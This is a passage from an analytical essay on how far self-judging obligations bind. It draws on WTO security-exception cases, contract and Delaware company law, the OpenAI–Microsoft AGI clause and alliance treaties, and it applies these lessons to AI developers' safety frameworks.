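A measure failed the plausibility test a year later, in *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020). Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar in 2017. Qatar complained that Saudi authorities had kept the Qatari state-owned broadcaster beIN from hiring lawyers in Saudi Arabia and had refused to prosecute a pirate channel that copied beIN's broadcasts. Saudi Arabia relied on a clause in the WTO's intellectual-property agreement that has the same wording as Article XXI.

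The panel accepted that there was an emergency. It also accepted the obstacles to hiring lawyers, because they fitted a general policy of ending contact with Qataris. But it could not see how prosecuting the pirates would require anybody in Saudi Arabia to deal with beIN or any other Qatari. According to Eichberger, this was the first time an international judicial body rejected a state's use of an expressly self-judging clause.

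The United States lost at an earlier step of the test. In 2018 it imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, arguing that imports were weakening industries important to national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained. In December 2022 the panels found that the tariffs broke trade rules and that Article XXI did not excuse them. The United States had pointed to excess capacity in the world's steel and aluminium industries, but the panels did not consider this grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. They therefore did not have to decide whether the United States was sincere.

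| Question | Who decides | Russia's transit limits | Saudi refusal to prosecute | US metal tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an emergency? | Panel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did the state identify genuine security interests? | State, in good faith | Yes, barely | Yes | Not reached |
| Could the measure plausibly protect them? | Panel, to a minimum standard | Yes | No | Not reached |
| Was the measure necessary? | State | Left to Russia | Not reached | Not reached |

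Both failures came on questions that the panels decided for themselves. This suggests that the conditions a safety framework attaches to a developer's judgement may constrain the developer more than a duty to judge honestly. Suppose a framework allows a developer to relax its safeguards "when a competitor has released a comparable model without them, if we consider this necessary". Under the panels' approach, an outsider could contest whether any competitor had released such a model, even if the developer was left to judge whether relaxing the safeguards was necessary.

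### The American position and the missing appeal court

The United States holds that Article XXI is entirely self-judging. It intervened in the Russian case to argue that WTO members had agreed to wording that exempts the exception from multilateral judgement, and that no legal criteria existed for judging what a state considers its essential security interests. On this view, a panel could take the case but should then find that it has nothing to decide.

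The American argument that states judge for themselves whether the GATT's security exception applies has considerable support. The panel conceded that the grammar allows this reading, and the International Court used the GATT's wording as its example of self-judging language in 1986. When a Dutch delegate complained during the drafting in 1947 that the exception was vague, the chairman replied that the atmosphere inside the planned trade organisation would be the only efficient guarantee against abuse. But the American argument is much stronger for "necessary" than for "in time of war". Outsiders may be badly placed to correct a state's view of what is necessary, but whether the state is at war does not depend on its view. The panel also read the drafting history differently, as giving states "some latitude" over their interests and the necessity of protecting them, but leaving the exception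 under the ordinary rules for settling disputes.

The United States has not had to win this argument, because a party can now block a panel report indefinitely by appealing it. A report takes legal effect when the WTO's members adopt it, which they do almost automatically unless a party appeals. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note, records that they adopted the Russian report on 26 April 2019, three weeks after its publication. An appeal suspends adoption until the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, has ruled. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, so it has had too few members to hear a new appeal since December 2019, and it had no members at the start of 2026.

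Saudi Arabia appealed in 2020 and the United States in January 2023. Because the WTO's appeals court has no judges, the rulings against them did not become binding. The countries that complained about the US metal tariffs could not get the WTO's permission to retaliate, and in June 2025 Washington doubled the rate on most imported steel and aluminium from 25 to 50 percent. Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to send their appeals to arbitrators instead, but the United States has not joined them. The panels could find a breach, but no authority could attach a consequence to it. The duty is therefore not legally binding in the full sense for a member willing to appeal to a court that cannot hear the case.

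### Does review constrain states or drive them away?

Schill and Briese think good-faith review can protect cooperation without taking the decision away from the state. They compare it with how domestic courts control officials who have discretion. Under this kind of review, judges impose mainly procedural limits, and they neither question the content of the decision nor weigh the national interest against other countries' interests. *Djibouti v. France* fits this well, since France did not have to hand over its file but had to explain its refusal.

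Eichberger agrees that the standard is lenient but considers the existence of any review a larger shift, because it moves authority from states to judges. Some states have tried to take that authority back. In a 2006 trade agreement with Peru, the United States added a footnote under which a tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" whenever a party invokes it. It made similar agreements with Panama, Colombia and South Korea. India has attached comparable terms to some of its agreements since 2005, and its 2018 investment treaty with Belarus makes such security decisions "non-justiciable".

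The dates of the early treaties don't show that good-faith review caused this. The United States signed the Peru agreement in April 2006, two years before *Djibouti v. France*. Investment arbitrators first endorsed such review six months after the signing, in a passing remark in another Argentine case. When it signed, the United States had more reason to worry about *CMS*, in which the arbitrators had refused to imply a self-judging power at all. India's later treaties fit the explanation better because they came after *Djibouti v. France*.

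Other governments have been more willing to accept review. Most of the states that intervened in the Russian case thought that the panel could review the exception, and some recent investment treaties forbid a party to apply its security exception arbitrarily. Russia had denied the panel's jurisdiction but welcomed the report as a "historic contribution", though it had just won the case. The United States, which was not a party, called the report "seriously flawed". The effect of review is hard to separate from the effect of power here, because a government that can absorb retaliation and block a court of appeal has less need for a system that also protects it from others.

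States can respond to review in this way because international courts depend on their consent. A company that operates in California can't exempt itself from that state's consumer-protection law by rewording its safety framework, but it can promise less. If courts began to review the sentence "we will not deploy unless we judge our safeguards sufficient", a cautious lawyer might advise the next developer to leave it out.

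## How do contract and company law treat duties left to one party's judgement?

An illusory promise, which leaves the party making it free not to perform, creates no contract. In English and American law, each side of a contract must give or promise something in return for what it gets, which lawyers call consideration. Suppose a hospital agrees to pay an AI developer $1 million for a year's access to a model, and the developer promises access "if it wishes". The hospital receives nothing in return for its promise to pay, so neither side is bound.

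Most published safety frameworks are not contracts, because nobody gives the developer anything in return for them. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without consideration when someone reasonably relied on it and was left worse off, but an ordinary member of the public would struggle to show that. Contract law therefore matters most when a developer puts a safety promise into an agreement with a customer, an investor or a government.

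### Honest dissatisfaction and reasonable dissatisfaction

Courts can often find a real promise in wording that seems to commit a party to nothing. Peter Mattei, a property developer, was planning a shopping centre and agreed to buy the land next door from Amelia Hopper for $57,500. He paid a $1,000 deposit and had 120 days to complete the purchase, which was conditional on a broker finding tenants on leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". Hopper pulled out before the 120 days ended. She argued that Mattei had never been bound, since he could always call the leases unsatisfactory, and the trial court agreed.

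In *Mattei v. Hopper*, the California Supreme Court reversed. Spence (1958) wrote for the majority that Mattei's duty to judge the leases honestly was enough to support the contract. A buyer in his position can reject the leases only if he is actually dissatisfied with them, not because he has found cheaper land elsewhere.

The agreement didn't mention good faith, so the court read the requirement into it. In a later case that relied on *Mattei*, the California Supreme Court said it was well established that every contract contains an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, under which neither party may injure the other's right to the benefits of the agreement.

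Spence accepted a stricter test for questions of commercial quality, operative fitness or mechanical utility, where a buyer's dissatisfaction must be *reasonable*. But he thought a lease involved too many factors for that test, including its length, the rent, the renewal options, the restrictions, and the tenant's finances and type of business.

In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), a federal appeals court applied the stricter test. Morin put up aluminium walls for an extension to a General Motors factory in Indiana, and they had to match the existing walls. The finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. General Motors' representative rejected the walls, and Baystone, the main contractor, replaced them and refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000. The contract made the owner's decision on "artistic effect" final and left it strictly to the owner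 to decide whether materials were acceptable. Morin still won, because a jury found that a reasonable owner would have been satisfied.

Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the apparently clear wording didn't settle the matter, because courts read reasonableness into a contract to approximate what the parties would have agreed had they foreseen the dispute. A supplier would not normally agree to depend on a customer's whim. The clauses looked like standard wording, and buyers don't choose unpainted aluminium for a factory mainly for its looks. He would have expected a different bargain for a portrait, because a court has no objective standard for reviewing the sitter's judgement.

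The reasonable-person test therefore applies when other knowledgeable people can judge the matter. The honesty test applies to matters of taste and to judgements that involve too many factors for an outside standard. Both tests are defaults that clear enough wording can displace.

An AI safety clause could fall under both. Whether a model's safeguards withstand attack resembles the question about the walls, because an outside red team can test them. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given the model's benefits and the alternatives, seems more like the question about the leases. If a contract required safeguards "satisfactory to the developer", the customer would do better to dispute whether the safeguards withstand attack than whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

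Courts also limit the duties they will imply. Epstein (1995), in a California appeal over the early recordings of the singer Tom Waits, considered a contract that let a record company choose whether to market the music. The company had paid substantial consideration, so the contract was enforceable without an implied duty of good faith, and the court declined to add one to an express freedom. An AI developer that supplies a working service has also given consideration. If its contract says that it may change its safeguards "at its sole election", a court that follows Epstein may take those words literally, leaving customers without an implied duty of good faith on which to challenge the change.

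### The English test looks at the reasoning too

Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of a BP oil tanker, disappeared from the ship in the North Atlantic in May 2009. His contract provided a death benefit of about $230,000, but not if "in the opinion of the Company" his death resulted from his own wilful act. A BP inquiry concluded that he had probably killed himself. A manager adopted that conclusion, and BP refused to pay his widow.

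Nobody showed that BP had been dishonest. The UK Supreme Court still found for the widow in *Braganza v. BP Shipping* (2015), by three votes to two. Lady Hale observed that a party whose decision affects both sides' rights has an obvious conflict of interest. She borrowed a test from the review of public officials, which has two parts:

- Did the decision-maker consider the relevant matters and leave out the irrelevant ones?
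- Was the result one that a rational decision-maker could have reached?

BP lost because its reasoning was flawed. Suicide is inherently unlikely, so a finding of suicide needs cogent evidence, and the manager had adopted the inquiry's view without asking whether the evidence was strong enough. The judges did not have to decide how Braganza had died. The two dissenters accepted much the same law but thought BP could reasonably reach its conclusion on the evidence.

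The *Braganza* test can catch some sincere but biased judgements that would pass a pure honesty test. The team that wanted to launch and sincerely put the risk at 9 percent, just under its limit, could still defend the figure. But if the team hadn't considered a red team's successful attack, the customer could challenge the decision on that ground, and the evidence would be in the team's working papers. However, some of the judges in *Braganza* relied on the special trust between employer and employee, and English courts don't apply the test to every contractual right. A party usually needs no good reason to use a plain right to terminate.

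### A lawyer's opinion obtained for the purpose

Some contracts leave the judgement to an outside professional whom the interested party chooses and pays. The Delaware litigation over Boardwalk Pipeline Partners is a hard case of this kind.

Loews Corporation, a conglomerate, formed Boardwalk in 2005 to hold its natural gas pipelines and sold some partnership units to the public. Loews controlled the general partner, which ran the business. Loews chose a partnership because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) let pipeline partnerships include a tax allowance in the costs used to set their maximum rates. In case that policy changed, the partnership agreement gave the general partner an option to buy out the public investors. To use it, the general partner needed a lawyer's opinion that Boardwalk's tax status was reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect on the maximum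 rates Boardwalk could charge. The opinion also had to be "acceptable to the general partner".

In March 2018 FERC proposed to end the tax allowance. Boardwalk's own managers expected little effect on its rates, but Loews asked the law firm Baker Botts for the opinion. The partner in charge, Michael Rosenwasser, had drafted the option in 2005. Traynor (2025), in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, reconstructs Rosenwasser's argument that rates depend on costs and costs include the allowance, so a pipeline's rates must fall if it loses the allowance.

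This left out that rates change only after a formal rate case, which was unlikely, and that FERC hadn't decided how to treat the pipelines' deferred-tax balances, which might offset the loss. The firm's expert on FERC called the "indicative rate" figures behind the analysis meaningless. One Baker Botts partner wrote "no effect–screw min" in his notes, which the court thought could reasonably mean "screw minority", referring to the public investors.

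Another law firm, Skadden, advised that the general partner could reasonably accept the opinion, but did not examine whether the opinion was right. The buyout closed on 18 July 2018 at $12.06 a unit, about $1.5 billion in total. Hours later FERC published its final decisions, which had no ascertainable effect on Boardwalk's maximum rates.

The investors' lawsuit has since produced four main rulings.

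1. In 2021 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, found that Baker Botts had not given its opinion in good faith. It awarded the investors almost $690 million plus interest.
2. In 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court overturned the award. The partnership agreement excused the general partner from damages unless it had acted in bad faith, and "conclusively presumed" good faith when it relied on professional advice. Skadden's advice was enough. The court did not decide whether the Baker Botts opinion was honest.
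3. In December 2025 the Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the opinion was not in good faith. The condition for the buyout had therefore failed, and the general partner had breached the agreement. It still owed no damages, but the court revived a claim that its parent, Loews, had wrongfully interfered with the contract.
4. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court clarified that the investors could also pursue a claim that the buyout had unjustly enriched Loews. Both claims went back to the Court of Chancery.

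The majority asked whether the lawyers had applied their independent expertise to the facts, not whether their answer was right. Skadden's approval could not make up for a dishonest opinion, because the requirement would then have given the investors no protection. Justice LeGrow, dissenting, thought the trial judge had applied a stricter test without saying so, by replacing the lawyers' reading of the option with his own and then treating much of what they did as evidence of bad faith. Any honesty test carries this risk, since a bad enough argument starts to look insincere. But the trial judge had also heard Rosenwasser testify and disbelieved him on many points, and the documents gave the judge's view some support.

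A court has found that the general partner broke its duty, but the general partner's own agreement protects it from paying for the breach. Whether anyone pays now depends on the claims against Loews. Loews describes the litigation as "potentially highly consequential" in its *2025 Annual Report* and has defended the 2018 process as appropriate (Loews, 2025).

An AI developer could write a similar clause, promising a customer that it will release a model only after "an evaluator acceptable to the developer" finds the safeguards sufficient. Under *Boardwalk*, the customer could argue that the evaluator had chosen its finding to fit the launch date, and the evaluator's drafts and notes would become evidence. But if the contract also presumed good faith whenever the developer relied on an expert, the customer might prove the breach and still recover nothing.

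### What directors have to try to find out

Company law puts a separate duty on a developer's directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts have required directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee their company since *In re Caremark* (1996). Directors breach this duty if they never try to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports.

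*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is one of the few cases in which shareholders got past the first stage. Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak from its products killed three people, and the company recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its staff. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received alarming test results for years, but the board's minutes contained no sign that directors had heard of them.

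Blue Bell's directors argued that the company followed food-safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court didn't think this was enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for an ice-cream company and the directors had to make their own effort to monitor it. The case later settled for $60 million without a trial.

Most such claims fail much earlier. Chancellor William Allen, who decided *Caremark*, called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The shareholders have to show bad faith rather than carelessness, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. The shareholders must also plead specific facts before they can force the company to hand over most of its internal documents, so they usually depend on board minutes.

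The lawsuit over SolarWinds, a software company, shows how much discretion the duty of oversight leaves directors. Hackers used the company's software to get into its customers' systems, and shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity once in the 26 months before the attack became public. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. The board had given the subject to two committees, and although one had neglected it, the court saw poor oversight rather than bad faith. It also doubted that the duty covers business risks, such as a criminal attack by outsiders, when the company itself has broken no law.

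An AI developer's board that never asks for safety test results runs some risk of liability under *Marchand*. A board that receives a bad red-team report, discusses it for an hour and approves the release is probably safe, even if the decision was poor. A statute that requires a developer to follow its own framework, as California's Senate Bill 53 does, strengthens the shareholders' position, because ignoring the framework then breaks the law. But the claim belongs to the company, which receives any damages, so outsiders harmed by a model can't bring it.

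### OpenAI's power to declare artificial general intelligence

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI once depended on whether OpenAI's own technology had reached a certain level of capability, a judgement much like the one in a safety framework. The agreement was commercial and did not concern safeguards, but the two companies, both well advised, rewrote it twice because of this judgement.

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, the deal contained a clause under which Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) gives the clause's definition of AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite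 Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a report that documents for OpenAI's investors instead defined AGI as systems with the "capability" to generate about $100 billion in profits.

Suppose the board had declared AGI and Microsoft had sued. The contract would have stood, because each company had given the other plenty of consideration. OpenAI might have cited Epstein's ruling to argue that the court should not interfere with an express power. Microsoft could reasonably have replied that the record company in that case was free to choose whether to market the songs, whereas OpenAI's board had to make a factual finding about a system before it could act.

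If the court had accepted that reply, it would have had to choose between honesty and reasonableness. Microsoft would have argued that other knowledgeable people can measure what a system does, as they could inspect Morin's walls. OpenAI would have answered that the definition doesn't settle which work counts as economically valuable, how reliable the system has to be, or whether it still "outperforms" a person if it costs ten times as much. Those gaps make AGI look more like Mattei's leases, so honesty is the more likely test. Microsoft would then have needed evidence that the directors didn't believe their own declaration, or that they had made it to escape the contract. The $100 billion figure would have helped less than it seems to, because it refers to what a system *could* earn, so the board could have declared AGI based on a forecast.

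The October 2025 agreement still let OpenAI declare AGI but required an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. It also made the verdict less important, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032 even if AGI came first (Exame, *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação*, 2026). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, according to a summary by Lockwood. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, as Microsoft (2025) announced.

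There was still a lot of money in the verdict. The Irish Times puts Microsoft's share at 20 percent of what OpenAI earned from selling its products. On an invented $20 billion of such sales a year, that is

0.2 × $20 billion = $4 billion

a year that OpenAI could have kept once the panel agreed with it. OpenAI therefore had a motive to declare AGI early, and the panel was a check on exactly that. A court would probably have had little to say about AGI itself, because courts generally leave an agreed expert's finding alone. They could have asked whether the panel was independent, whether it had answered the question in the contract and whether OpenAI had given it honest information.

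Under the announced terms, the panel could only verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. This suited Microsoft, which feared an early declaration. Under a safety framework, however, the developer is usually tempted not to find that a model has crossed a threshold. A panel that could only check positive findings would be almost useless against that temptation, so it would need the power to open an inquiry itself.

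In April 2026 the companies dropped the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI pays it a capped share of revenue through 2030, however far the technology advances. The panel is gone, and according to Exame, OpenAI has no formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports another revision in July, but the main change it describes, the end of Microsoft's exclusive access, was already part of the April terms.

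| Version | Who judges whether AGI exists | What a court could probably decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Whether the board judged honestly, and perhaps whether it judged reasonably |
| October 2025 | OpenAI first, then the expert panel | Whether the panel was independent, properly informed and answered the right question |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Whether a date has passed and whether payments have reached the cap |

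A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The April terms are the easiest of the three to enforce, because a judge only has to check dates and the accounts. The companies could rely on dates because they were dividing money and access. A safety framework can also set dates by which a developer must run its tests or publish the results, but somebody still has to judge whether the model is dangerous.

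## Do collective-security promises hold when each state decides what it owes?

Governments that promise to defend one another can't replace a disputed judgement with a date, as Microsoft and OpenAI could, because nobody knows when an attack will come, how large it will be or what help will be useful. They leave much to later judgement, which courts almost never supervise. Their record is therefore good evidence on whether a duty can be binding in practice when no court enforces it.

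Under such a promise, somebody has to judge whether an attack has occurred and what help each state then owes.

### What the treaties leave open

The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, began in January 1920. Its founding treaty, printed with notes in the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, contained two promises of protection. Under Article 10, members promised to "respect and preserve" one another's territory and independence against outside aggression. The Council, the League's executive body, could only "advise" them on how to fulfill this obligation.

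Article 16 was much stricter. A member that went to war in breach of the Covenant's rules for settling disputes was treated as having committed an act of war against all the others. They undertook to cut off all trade, finance and personal contact with the aggressor "immediately". The military obligation was looser, since the Council only recommended what forces each member should send.

Article 16 doesn't specify who decides whether a breach has occurred. The drafters had written a self-judging clause into Article 15, under which members kept the right to take "such action as they shall consider necessary" if the Council could not agree on a dispute. Article 16 has no such wording, so by the reasoning the International Court of Justice later used in *Nicaragua*, a breach was a question of fact, not of each member's opinion.

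The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 lets each party decide how to assist an ally under attack, but not whether to assist. In NATO's published text, Article 5 treats an armed attack on one party in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each party "will assist" the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The treaty also requires parties to act "forthwith" and with the aim of restoring security. An ally that made only a small contribution would comply if it honestly thought that was enough, but not if it believed troops were necessary.

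*NATO's Response to Aggression*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CEPA, says the words "they agree that" in Article 5 require all allies to vote on whether an armed attack has occurred. NATO does decide by consensus in practice, but the phrase more naturally introduces what the parties agreed in 1949, and the article doesn't mention a vote. On that reading, an ally could help a victim of attack without waiting for the others.

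Under Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, if a member state is the victim of armed aggression on its territory, the others owe it aid and assistance "by all the means in their power". This is closer to an objective standard than anything in NATO's Article 5, but the next sentence weakens it by protecting the "specific character" of certain members' defence policies, which covers neutral countries such as Ireland and Austria. The EU's own court has almost no jurisdiction over foreign and security policy, so each government decides what is in its power, and its decision is usually final.

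| Promise | Who decides that an attack has occurred | Who decides what help is due |
|---|---|---|
| League, Article 10 | Nobody named | Each member, on the Council's advice |
| League, Article 16 | Nobody named; each member after 1921 | The treaty for economic measures, later relaxed; each member for military ones |
| NATO, Article 5 | Nobody named; the allies by consensus in practice | Each ally |
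| EU, Article 42(7) | Nobody named; the victim invokes it in practice | Each member, under a strict standard that no court applies |

### How League members took the judgement back

The League's members soon began to worry about their obligations under Article 16, which might require a small country to blockade a powerful neighbour. The Scandinavian governments asked for exemptions. In 1921 the Council appointed an International Blockade Commission, and in October the Assembly, where every member had a vote, adopted nineteen resolutions on how to apply the article. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a law-review article written soon after the Locarno security treaties of 1925, describes the debate.

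The delegates disagreed about who should decide whether a member had broken the Covenant. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia wanted the Council alone to decide, and Carlo Schanzer of Italy also thought it dangerous to let each state decide when to start a blockade. The Dutch delegate argued that each state should be free to judge for itself, with support from the British delegate and from Lord Robert Cecil, who represented South Africa. Resolution 4 adopted the Dutch position and left each member to decide whether a breach had occurred, though it added that members could not neglect their duties under Article 16 without breaking the treaty.

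The resolutions also relaxed the response to a breach. The Assembly rejected the Commission's proposal to let the Council "fix" a date for starting sanctions, so the Council would only recommend one. Members could begin by withdrawing the heads of their diplomatic missions and maintain consular relations for as long as possible. The Assembly described all this as guidance until formal amendments took effect, and the main amendments never did. One would have had the Council give an opinion on whether a breach had occurred, without counting the votes of the accused state or its victim. *Proposed Amendments to the Covenant of the League of Nations*, an editorial comment on the 1921 changes, complained that Article 16 still left out the League's new court.

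In 1923 Canada proposed a resolution that would have left the constitutional authorities of each League of Nations member to decide how far Article 10 obliged it to use its armed forces. Persia, which had more reason than Canada to fear invasion, cast the only vote against. This defeated the resolution, because the Assembly needed unanimity, but most of the large powers had now made clear that they read Article 10 as leaving that decision to each member.

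### Ethiopia in 1935

Italy invaded Ethiopia, another League member, on 3 October 1935. Four days later the other members of the Council found that Italy had violated the Covenant. In the Assembly, some fifty governments agreed, and only Austria, Hungary and Albania sided with Italy. Each government gave its own opinion, as the 1921 resolution envisaged, with no binding ruling to follow. Almost all gave the right one, even though many would lose trade because of sanctions.

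The response was much weaker than the finding. Members stopped selling arms to Italy almost at once, and about six weeks later they banned loans to Italy, imports from it and some exports to it, but they did not cut off its oil supply. Britain and France also left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. In December their foreign ministers drafted a secret plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia, but the plan collapsed when the press published it. Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the sanctions ended on 15 July.

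Mussolini reportedly told Hitler later that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. He may have exaggerated, since the United States was outside the League and could have sold him oil. But League members had promised a complete break in trade under Article 16, and they chose a partial one.

This case only partly supports blaming the decision to let members judge for themselves, because they judged the breach correctly and then did less than the treaty required. Britain and France wanted Italy as an ally against Germany. They also sat permanently on the Council, so giving the Council the final say would have left the decision with the same reluctant governments.

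Manchuria is better evidence that it matters who decides whether an obligation applies. Japan began seizing this region of China in September 1931 without declaring war. In February 1933 the League's Assembly found against Japan, whose own vote did not count, according to the U.S. State Department. But the Assembly did not declare that Japan had "resorted to war" in the sense of Article 16, so members never had to impose sanctions. They agreed only not to recognise the new regime, and Japan left the League.

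### Why Article 5 lets each ally choose

The United States had stayed out of the League partly because senators feared that Article 10 would commit American troops without a vote in Congress. The same problem came up when Western governments negotiated the North Atlantic Treaty. In March 1948, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had promised one another "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power", and they wanted a similar promise from the United States.

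American negotiators of the North Atlantic Treaty could not promise to go to war automatically, because under the US Constitution only Congress can declare war. Senators Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, whose support the treaty needed, objected in early 1949 to language that seemed to promise war in advance. The compromise let each state choose its response but still expressly mentioned armed force, as the Europeans wanted. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, explained that the country would not automatically be at war if an ally was attacked, but would have to judge honestly what was necessary and then act on that judgement. Judges later applied a similar good-faith standard to self-judging clauses, but no court was going to apply one to the treaty.

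The looser wording thus persuaded the strongest state, the United States, to join, though it had never accepted the stricter terms of Article 16. A strict promise may protect people less than a loose one if the most important party will make only the loose one.

### What allies did after September 2001

NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Pruitt, 2018, *What Is NATO's Article 5?*). On 12 September the allies agreed that the article would apply if the attacks had come from abroad. On 2 October, after American officials had briefed them on the evidence against al-Qaeda, they confirmed that it did apply. The allies therefore made the decision together, although mostly on information from the country that had been attacked.

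The NATO allies then agreed to eight measures that the United States requested, including more intelligence-sharing and access to ports and airfields. NATO surveillance aircraft patrolled American skies from October 2001 to May 2002, and NATO ships began to patrol the eastern Mediterranean. The United States chose to run the first phase of the war in Afghanistan itself, with countries it selected. American preference limited NATO's role at that stage more than allied reluctance did.

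Many allies later sent troops to Afghanistan, where more than a thousand soldiers from countries other than the United States died. Most of the troops served under a UN Security Council mandate, so Article 5 did not strictly require their presence. Their governments probably acted more out of loyalty to the alliance and a wish to keep American protection than because of the treaty's wording. Still, they accepted heavy losses for an ally under a promise that let each decide what it owed.

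The EU's stricter clause produced a similar pattern. France invoked Article 42(7) after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and every other member state offered support. Germany sent reconnaissance aircraft and a frigate to help the campaign against Islamic State and expanded its deployment in Mali. Others offered much less. France negotiated with each government separately, and nobody tested whether any of them had used "all the means in their power", as the clause requires.

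### Article 5 in 2026

Doubts about the treaty's credibility have grown, although its wording has not changed. At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, all 32 allies reaffirmed Article 5 and set a target of spending 5 percent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035. On his way there, President Donald Trump told reporters that his commitment to the article depended on one's definition of it. In January 2026 he threatened eight European allies with tariffs in a dispute over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, but later withdrew the threat and ruled out using force.

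The Greenland dispute exposed a gap in the North Atlantic Treaty. Article 5 applies to an armed attack on a party and doesn't exempt an attack by another party. But if the allies have to decide by consensus whether an attack has occurred, the attacker can block the finding. The League of Nations' rules were better in this respect because they didn't count the votes of the parties to a dispute towards unanimity.

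Congress has tried to make American policy harder to reverse. A law from December 2023 bars the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Another, from December 2025, restricts cuts that would leave fewer than 76,000 American troops in Europe for more than 45 days. But neither law obliges a president to defend an ally. Article 5 has let each member take such action "as it deems necessary" since 1949, so if allies trust it less than they did ten years ago, it is because they have changed their minds about how an American president would use that discretion.

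### Acting first and answering afterwards

A state under attack can't wait for a court to decide whether it may shoot back. Governments once concluded from this that each state was the only judge of whether it needed to go to war in self-defence. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, they renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The pact doesn't mention self-defence, but the American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, assured the other governments that each kept this right and that a nation "alone is competent to decide whether circumstances require recourse to war in self-defense".

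German defendants relied on this view at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried the Nazi leadership in 1945–46. They argued that Germany had invaded Norway in 1940 to forestall an Allied landing, and that Germany alone could decide whether this was necessary. The Tribunal examined the German plans and found that Germany had invaded to obtain bases, not to stop an imminent landing. It also rejected the claim that Germany alone could decide, holding that whether an act was aggressive or defensive must ultimately be open to investigation and adjudication "if international law is ever to be enforced".

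Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge at the parallel trial in Tokyo, took the opposite view in his dissent, arguing that if each state had kept the right to judge its own self-defence, the pact had not made any war illegal. This is the sceptic's argument again, and it relies on Kellogg's assurance. The Nuremberg answer is that a threatened state has to decide alone at first whether self-defence is justified, but that others can make the final judgement. That answer has a practical weakness, since the trial could be held only after Germany had lost the war.

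The UN Charter of 1945 makes the same division permanent. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and others may help it. The state must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and its right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The North Atlantic Treaty repeats the duty to report in the second paragraph of its Article 5 (EATA, *Washington Treaty*).

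The International Court of Justice has treated self-defence as a question of fact for judges to decide. In *Nicaragua* it held that a state can't claim to be defending another unless the victim has declared that it was attacked and asked for help. It also noted that the United States had not reported to the Security Council, and said such a failure could be evidence that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case about American attacks on Iranian installations in the Gulf, it called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", with no room for discretion. That test is much harder to meet than the one the trade panel applied to Russia, under which the state itself decided what was necessary.

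But an outside judgement doesn't guarantee a consequence. Russia claimed self-defence under Article 51 when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, then vetoed a Security Council resolution against the invasion. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russian forces stayed in Ukraine. Most governments didn't accept the self-defence claim, which made it easier for them to justify sanctioning Russia and arming Ukraine.

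### How often do allies keep their word?

Single cases can support almost any view of alliances, so political scientists have tried to count how often allies keep their promises. In an early attempt in 1980, Alan Sabrosky looked at wars between 1816 and 1965 and found that allies fought alongside their partners only 27 percent of the time.

Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell thought this count was unfair because it treated every alliance as a promise to fight in every war. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), they checked what each treaty required. A country that had promised only to stay neutral kept its word by staying out, and a promise to help against Russia did not apply to a war with France. By this measure, states honoured their commitments about 75 percent of the time in wars between 1816 and 1944.

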